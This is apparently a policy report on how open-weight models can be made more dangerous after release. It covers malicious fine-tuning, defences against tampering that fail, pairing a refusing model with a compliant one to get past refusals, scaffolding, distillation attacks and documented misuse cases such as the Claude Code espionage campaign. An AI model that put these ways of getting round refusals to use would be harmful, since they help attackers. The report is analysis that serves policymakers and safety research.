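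According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### What the comparison left untested

OpenAI's argument resembles the known-safe reference argument. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it concluded that gpt-oss is below High too. This version is much stronger because OpenAI measured performance on several dangerous skills instead of inferring it from general ability. But it still depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly and on the tests covering the skills that matter.

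OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested competing open models without the same training or tools. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had, so the study's answer to that question was cautious. But the comparison could not show how dangerous someone could make DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

Wallace and colleagues list other gaps in their tests. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple. They did not try further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and nobody tested whether a novice with the model could do more in a laboratory than one without it.

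My main worry is the choice of baseline. Suppose developers release five open models, each three points better than the last on some dangerous skill. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet the fifth model is 12 points better than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this sequence, and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the change from existing models.

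The baseline has risen a long way since then, at least in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published its weights in July 2026. They found that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model at this kind of work a month earlier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

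K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the attack was easier than breaking into a well-run company would be. OpenAI used a different test, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a new open model could now be much better at hacking than gpt-oss was, yet appear to add little to what is already available.

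K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker would have few refusals to remove. UK AISI / CAISI report no results for a fine-tuned version. Since gpt-oss failed mainly because it lacked general skill, specialist training might achieve more with a model that has it. The failure to improve gpt-oss in 2025 is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning would fail to improve K3.

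### Putting back what the developers left out

Experiments on biological models give a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning can add an ability, because the developers withheld the relevant data from training. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of human language. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. Two teams then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on viral sequences.

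Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and kept another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a separate copy on viruses that infect bacteria. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a much larger collection. The table's first two rows come from Black's team and the third from Wei's.

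| Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting unseen viral genomes (perplexity; lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for the control |
| Picking out mutations that help a virus evade immunity (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Ranking the effects of mutations (correlation with laboratory results) | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar for a protein model trained without exclusions |

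Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and 3.55 is only a modest improvement. The difference from the control was not statistically significant. Perplexity fell to 2.16 on the 110 genomes used for training, so the model learned those sequences far better than it learned anything general about viruses. The immune evasion result is a more worrying kind of result because it concerned a virus absent from all the training data, but the existing specialised tool makes those predictions better.

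Fine-tuning on some viruses restored more of the model's ability to predict close relatives than distant ones. Wei and colleagues held back one species and trained the model on others in the same genus. After less than an hour of computing on one chip, it predicted the missing species about as well as ordinary DNA. The effect was much weaker when the held-back viruses were from a different genus than the training viruses. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20% but remained above the level for ordinary DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly.

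Wei and colleagues also found that the model had some of the ability before fine-tuning. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, without changing any weights, and used it to rank mutations. The correlation was 0.159, almost as high as after fine-tuning. Excluding the data had made the model seem to lack this knowledge in its ordinary outputs, but it still contained some relevant information that an evaluator who looked only at those outputs would have missed.

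These findings do not show that a fine-tuned model would enable someone to cause a pandemic. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say that malicious users could not readily exploit the model's current abilities. Neither team tested whether the fine-tuned model could design a working virus. I think GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* is right that leaving data out of training slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that retraining such a model has historically taken time and skill.

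### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could try to make models that resist fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, such as the TAR method by Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how far it succeeds, and adjusts the model's weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its useful abilities. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity that harmful material produces, so that the model cannot use that activity to build a coherent answer.

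Developers of these defences have reported impressive results that other researchers have often failed to reproduce, according to a review by Casper and others cited by Hossain and colleagues. Papers often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in tests by outsiders the best defences withstood several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues cite two re-evaluations in which the TAR defence struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

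*TamperBench* also re-evaluated TAR, and its results were no better. On the version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had released, the defence lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the model's general score fell from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it, so few people would choose to use it. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part of it from answers in the wrong format.

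Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability, and the attacks still succeeded. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

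The defences did better against a weak attack that used few fine-tuning steps and only a small share of harmful data. After the team tuned one defence, Booster, for that attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A full-strength attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 on every model. A defence like this might keep Company B from weakening M's refusals by accident, but it would not stop someone trying to remove them.

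This imbalance seems hard to avoid, because Company A has to choose which attacks to simulate before it releases M, while attackers can study the finished weights and try different methods until one works. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode under continued training, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks used during training.

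### Leaving hazardous text out of language models

Filtering pre-training data looks more promising in language models than the Evo 2 results might suggest. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training and did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

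The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as the defences applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This makes sense if refusals only suppress knowledge a model still has, because an attacker can remove them quickly but has to teach missing knowledge from the beginning.

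The 10,000-step attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least $1 million. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat an attack that costs about as much as removing refusals. It is still unknown how well filtering would work against a well-funded attacker with good data.

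The tests also measured factual knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and not the ability to make anything. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed many of the questions that a model could answer with such tricks.

A filter on pre-training data has to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction, and found no noticeable loss of biological skill. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject may still learn most of the same material. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data to confuse the model further. This brought no clear benefit over filtering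 and often improved the filtered models' scores on questions about hazardous biology.

I suspect the apparent conflict with the Evo 2 results arises partly because the studies used different standards. Black's and Wei's teams showed that fine-tuning could restore some of an ability, though the restored ability was weak. O'Brien's team asked whether a filtered model would remain much less capable than an unfiltered one. There may also be a real difference between the models, since related viruses share much of their DNA and a model can learn about one from another. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question.

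Even a thorough filter doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it to answer well. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model's help may add little then.

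Filtering training data also works best where dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from useful knowledge. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and still have a model that is good at most of biology. Filtering is much harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need the same skills, and a strict filter would probably make the model poor at programming.

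## How can tools, extra computing and other models make a released model more dangerous?

O'Brien and colleagues left hazardous biology out of their models' training data, but the models could still use a hazardous passage when someone put it in the prompt. Like this one, many post-deployment enhancements (changes after release that make a model more capable) don't require changing the weights. For example, people can connect a model to tools, let it work for longer or pair it with another model. They can also use it to build a new model through merging or distillation.

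### Software around the model

By itself, a language model only produces text. Scaffolding is software that acts on the text. A typical scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

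Suppose a company asks Model M why its website is slow. In a chat window, M can only list likely causes. With a scaffold, and no change to its weights, M can time each page, read the server's logs, change a setting and see whether the change helped.

Being able to check its work helps a model most when the task is long. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task in about 19% of attempts. If the scaffold lets the model test each step, and it catches and fixes half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5% and it completes the task in about 44% of attempts.

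Long tasks also produce more text than a model can read at once. McFadyen and colleagues therefore had the model write a summary whenever the record of its work passed 130,000 tokens. The summary replaced the earlier part of the record.

In retrieval, software searches a library of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts it never learned. If Company A tests M without a library, the tests measure M's recall and reasoning, but not what M could do with a specialist's collection of papers.

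### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare enhancements, because one may raise a mathematics score by ten points while another improves a programming score by five. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, training compute. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

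1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the enhancement.
2. Measure how well it performs with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a similar model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Company A trained Model M with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose M scores 50% on a test of network administration, and 60% once it has a search tool. If similar models without the tool reach 60% only when their developers use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, then:

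compute-equivalent gain = (4 × 10^26) / (8 × 10^25) = 5

On this test, M with a search tool performs like a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the threshold, but M's training total is still 8 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing to train the larger model would cost about $280 million, compared with $56 million for M. Training M to use the tool would cost about $56,000 if it took 0.1% of M's original compute.

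The figure of 0.1% is realistic for the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
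| Web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Same |
| Retrieval | Over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Same |

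Many of the gains are lower bounds because of how the survey derived them. For instance, the first row comes from a 6.7-billion-parameter model that used tools to outperform GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The comparison shows that the gain was more than 20-fold, but not how much more.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and are not highly confident in any single estimate, but they consider the estimates informative as a group. Papers that introduce a method also tend to feature tests on which it does well, which would push the estimates up. A fivefold gain on network administration would not make M as capable overall as a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, because more training compute helps with almost everything, while a tool like a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

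A regulator also cannot multiply the gains in the table to find out what someone could achieve with all of them. Researchers have combined several enhancements with good results, but Davidson and colleagues did not know how much total improvement was possible, or how the gains would change as models grew. Developers have adopted many of these methods since 2023. If M could already browse the web during its initial evaluation, its test scores include that gain. The gap comes only from improvements that the evaluators did not try.

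### Buying more computing for each task

Running a trained model is called inference, and anyone who uses a model can use more computing for inference. The model can then make one long attempt, in which it explores options and corrects its mistakes, or several short ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites evidence that a smaller model can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems if the user allocates this computing well. But the gains depend on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers, according to the survey.

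The most detailed measurements concern cybersecurity. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 80% time horizons, which are like METR's time horizons but require a model to complete tasks 80% of the time instead of half. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, had already published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. In a separate study, AISI tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. The table gives the main results.

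| Measurement | Token budgets compared | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of the leading models | 2.5 million and 50 million | Rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| 80% time horizon of one recent model | 2.5 million and 50 million | Rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Short cyber tasks solved | 10 million and 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only with more than 10 million |
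| Progress through simulated attacks | 10 million and 100 million | Up to 59% more |

These gains are cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for a run of up to 50 million tokens. According to the study of simulated attacks, the person running the model needs no particular technical skill to benefit. Letting M run for longer takes only money and time, not the expertise and data needed to fine-tune it for hacking.

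In 2025, OpenAI's researchers had found much less room to improve gpt-oss's hacking scores. Differences between the models may explain this. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results until about November 2025, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure. Newer models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so gaining another 11 points would take a total of 200 million tokens. At some point, extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular therefore proposes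 measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. This may be more useful to a regulator than a success rate because it can be compared with what an attacker could afford.

A larger token budget also does little to help a model that lacks the necessary skill. When McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens for the attack on the company network, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level. In the study of simulated attacks, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026, a far larger gain than a tenfold increase in budget produced.

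Repeated attempts can add little for the same reason. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a small open model fine-tuned for cybersecurity solved 7.7% of one benchmark's tasks with one attempt at each, and 9.6% with two. If every task had the same 7.7% chance of success, two attempts would have solved 14.8%. The smaller gain suggests that the model could not solve many of the tasks however often it tried.

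It is unclear how far the cyber results extend to other dangers. AISI reports that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that suggests a laboratory procedure usually cannot test it, so extra computing may help less in biology, at least until people connect models to automated laboratories.

These results mean that any report that Model M passed a test should state the token budget used. According to AISI, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI acknowledges that the limit it uses to track trends, 2.5 million tokens, is relatively low. Evaluators can instead report scores at several budgets, but the number of tokens people can afford will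 change after release. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, someone with $10 can give M 500 million tokens instead of 50 million.

### Combining two models that pass their tests

An attacker can combine several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly complied. The capable models were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3. The weaker ones were six open models, including Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

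The researchers gave the capable model only work that was harmless in itself and left the harmful part to the weaker model, so they did not have to get around the capable model's refusals. A person decided how to divide the work in two of the tasks, and the weaker model decided in the other two. As a control, the researchers also divided the work but gave every part to the same model, to check that any gain came from using two models and not just from splitting the task.

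The table gives results for three of the tasks. For each model alone, it uses whichever score was higher, with or without splitting.

| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Scripts for hacking (Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

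The fourth task was to write tweets that would lower a person's opinion of a politician. The pair beat each model alone by about 5% when the tweets had to work on one person, and by 33% when they had to work on two people at once.

The first row of the table shows the largest jump in the code experiment. Mixtral 8x7B could already write flawed code in 25% of cases, and Opus raised this only to 31%. The smallest gain was for a version of Llama 2, which went from 0% to 4%.

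Writing a harmful program takes both skill and willingness. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but refused, while Llama 2 70B was willing but not good enough. Both models will therefore pass a test of whether a single model produces the harmful program. But an attacker can get the skill from one model and the willingness from the other, so two models that are each safe alone may not be safe when someone uses both.

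The study shows a gain only where the models had complementary strengths and the difficult part of the task looked harmless on its own, so it does not show that most pairs are dangerous. Two of the Claude models paired together still scored between 0% and 4% on flawed code. The attacker also has to be limited in some way, since someone who could write the program unaided would gain little from either model. Jones and colleagues mainly studied attackers who want to automate the work and must fix their strategy in advance.

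This study counted a model as safe if it rarely produced the harmful output itself. A developer could also object that a safe model is one that gives an attacker no substantial help, in which case Opus was never safe on these tasks and there is no paradox. But that standard is very hard to meet. Jones and colleagues point out that a model whose only skill was explaining things clearly could still help an attacker by preparing material for a weaker model. A frontier definition that covered every model capable of such help would be badly overinclusive, because it would include almost any useful model.

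The evidence has weaknesses. GPT-4, rather than a security expert, judged whether the programs worked, and it also simulated the people reading the tweets. The researchers did not search thoroughly for ways around Claude's refusals, so attacking Claude directly might have worked better than pairing it with another model. None of the tasks involved anything close to catastrophic harm.

The models came out between 2022 and 2024, and the balance between open and closed models has since changed. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Jones and colleagues found that pairs of models generally did better when either model improved, so today's pairs are probably far more capable. But an attacker whose open model is nearly as good as the closed one has less reason to use both. Combinations may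 now matter most in fields where closed models have kept a larger lead.

### Testing a model with partners

Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use, because each new release creates new combinations. But no evaluator can test them all. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each of these can use different tools or divide the work in different ways. Model M may also become dangerous only when combined with another model that doesn't exist yet.

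The reply is correct, but evaluators learn something from testing a sample of prompts even though they can't test every one. Company A could test M with a handful of strong partners. It would need to try M both as the capable model that does the innocent work and as the willing model that finishes a job that a better one started. Jones and colleagues tested all 15 pairings of three capable and five weaker models on flawed code, so testing a few pairings is feasible.

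Their results also show that choosing which models to pair is hard, because a model's score alone may not predict how well it does with a partner. An evaluator with time to test only one weaker model might pick the one that scores best alone. On flawed code, that was Mixtral 8x7B, which reached 31% with Opus. The evaluator would then have missed the two most dangerous pairs. Mistral 7B scored slightly lower alone but reached 50% with Opus, and Llama 2 70B scored almost nothing alone but reached 43%.

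Monitoring is a weak substitute for such tests. If M were hosted, Company A could monitor requests to it, but in this kind of misuse the capable model receives only harmless requests. The attacker uses a different model for the harmful step, possibly on their own computer.

### Merging weights

Someone can also merge two models into one. Merging works best when both models come from the same original, because their corresponding weights tend to have similar functions. In a simple version, software calculates how each fine-tuned model's weights differ from the original's and adds both sets of differences to the original. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, Model M, 0.56 in one fine-tuned version and 0.47 in another. The merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The software repeats this for every weight, which requires no training data and very little computing.

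The merged model is a derivative model, meaning one made from earlier models. It may combine the skills of both parents, or it may be worse than either because the changes interfere with each other. If one parent no longer refuses harmful requests, the merged model may not refuse them either. The parents' test results do not establish which of these outcomes has occurred, so the merged model needs its own evaluation. A merge can take minutes and a serious evaluation takes weeks, so evaluators could not keep up with all the models that hobbyists merge.

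Merging also makes compute harder to count. Suppose Company C had fine-tuned M directly, instead of starting from Company B's version, and somebody then merged B's model with C's. If the regulator counts M's original training once, the total is 8 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the regulator adds the two models' totals, it counts M's training twice and gets 1.9 × 10^26. Either way, the merged model is above a threshold of 10^26, although whoever merged the models did almost none of the computing.

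### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also write practice problems for the student or grade its attempts. Unlike merging, distillation works without access to the teacher's weights and between models with completely different designs.

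Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The student model learns from whichever of the teacher model's answers its developer chooses to include, so it can learn the teacher's skills without the teacher's refusals. Filters that run alongside the teacher do not carry over to the student.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a student model on a larger teacher model's explanations takes about 2.5% of the student's original compute and gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. If Company B did this with Model M, it would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 8.2 × 10^25, still below 10^26. The total would be the same whether the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train or a hundred times as much. A definition that counts only the student's compute therefore misses the teacher's contribution. New York's lawmakers addressed this problem in a clause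 they later dropped.

There is now considerable evidence that companies distil their competitors' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

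The reported numbers have since grown. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused people linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between late April and early June. In September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May to July.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used the February findings to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and similar records, which outsiders cannot check. Google and OpenAI reported such campaigns in the same month, according to Lawfare, but they have the same commercial interest.

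In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar accusation in a joint advisory. They named six companies and stated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, with distillation at the core of their development strategy. This is the strongest corroboration so far because the agencies have sources that private companies lack, but the US government is not a neutral party, given its technological rivalry with China.

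How much the students gained is much less certain, because the number of exchanges measures only how much data a company collected. The two most recent GLM models from Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, illustrate this uncertainty. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models, but they did not prove it. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and that all of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments.

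Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Both accounts may be true, since developers can use another company's model to create reinforcement learning tasks.

GLM-5.3 gained much stronger abilities through later training of an existing base model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete software attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed the model and ranked it as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. A regulator who had evaluated the base model when GLM-5.2 came out in June would have had an outdated result by September.

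A distilled model may not match the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made through unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can in principle overtake the original, because its developer can add other data, do further reinforcement learning or distil from a second model.

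An evaluation of the teacher therefore gives a rough idea of what a student might learn, but only a test of the student can show whether it did learn it and whether it refuses to use it. The teacher's developer may not know that the student exists. The developer of a hosted model can at least limit how many of the model's answers others collect. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by about 90% to 99%. Company A cannot do this with Model M, because anyone with a copy of the weights can generate as many answers as they like.

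## Has this kind of harm happened?

People have altered released models and done serious harm with them, most clearly by making sexual images of real people, including children. Hackers also use AI models widely, but most well-documented attacks involve unaltered models running on a developer's servers. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to either practice.

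The last column of this table applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two figures most often proposed.

| Case | Testing before release | What changed afterwards, and who changed it | Recorded harm | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of real people, 2022–2024 | UK law required none | About 2,800 users of one website fine-tuned image models on photographs of particular people | Almost 35,000 models with almost 15 million downloads | Not early Stable Diffusion; unknown for Flux |
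| Child sexual abuse imagery, 2025 | UK law required none | Offenders fine-tuned models, some on pictures of known victims | 8,029 images and videos confirmed by one charity | Unknown, probably not |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic tested capabilities and safeguards | A Chinese state-sponsored group built software around the model | Attacks on about 30 organisations | Probably |
| Hacking with DeepSeek, 2026 | Unknown | One hacker connected the model to an open-source agent | Data theft from three organisations, all by hand | Unknown |
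| Ransomware in UK schools, 2026 | Unknown | Criminals apparently used an AI agent | Break-ins at several schools | Unknown |

### Image models trained to depict a particular person

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022, and Black Forest Labs did the same with Flux in August 2024. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two model-sharing websites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for versions fine-tuned to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. On Civitai they counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. One of these models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled about 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux individually and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign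 that any of the women had consented.

Most of the variants are small LoRA files that work with the original model. Some of their makers report training them on as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, 15 minutes of training on a home computer is enough to get results.

Testing Stable Diffusion before release could not have revealed this ability, because the original model could draw people but not a private individual whose face was not in its training data. Adding a person's likeness to a model is much easier than adding a skill. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw a particular person cost almost nothing, whereas OpenAI's well-funded attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved very little.

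These counts measure the supply of models, not the harm they did. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and a download doesn't show what the user made. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models are tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders have a good reason to leave such tags off because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people.

Offenders also fine-tune models to make child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark web forum that offered 202 fine-tuned models in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery and works to remove it, confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, and 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category.

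The rise in videos exaggerates the overall growth. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. The total therefore rose by about 15%, while still images fell by about a third. The charity's analysts saw offenders take up several open video models as soon as they came out in 2025, and think this may have contributed to the shift to video. The analysts do not record which model produced each item, and the counts depend on where they look and what the public reports. The forum is firmer evidence that adapted models cause some of the harm.

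### Did a frontier definition fail here?

No plausible frontier definition would have covered the first version of Stable Diffusion. Training it took about 150,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless models.

Stable Diffusion is a foundation model, but it produces only images, and a variant that depicts one person is even narrower. A law against catastrophic misuse is not underinclusive for leaving them out because, like a biased hiring tool, they fall outside its purpose. The harm to victims is grave, but legislators who want to prevent it need a rule about sexual imagery, since changing a FLOP threshold would not help much.

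In the image cases, thousands of people outside the developers made harmful adaptations within two years of an open release. These cases are still relevant to frontier models because they show what happens when many people want such adaptations and can make them cheaply.

### Hackers who build software around a hosted model

In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic describes the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had built software that let Claude do most of the work with little human direction, and a handful of the attacks succeeded.

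The group's scaffolding was a post-deployment enhancement, and nobody altered Claude's weights. Anthropic could detect and stop the campaign because it hosted the model. Company A could not have done so with a downloaded copy of Model M.

Some misuse involves no enhancement. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that a company that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT to help it decrypt messages stolen from a Western think tank. The company used the chatbot much as any programmer would, and evaluators could have tried the same requests before release.

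Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the 2025 group's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anyone can now download software that provides much of the same scaffolding. A Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of extracting data on roughly 200 customers of one software company.

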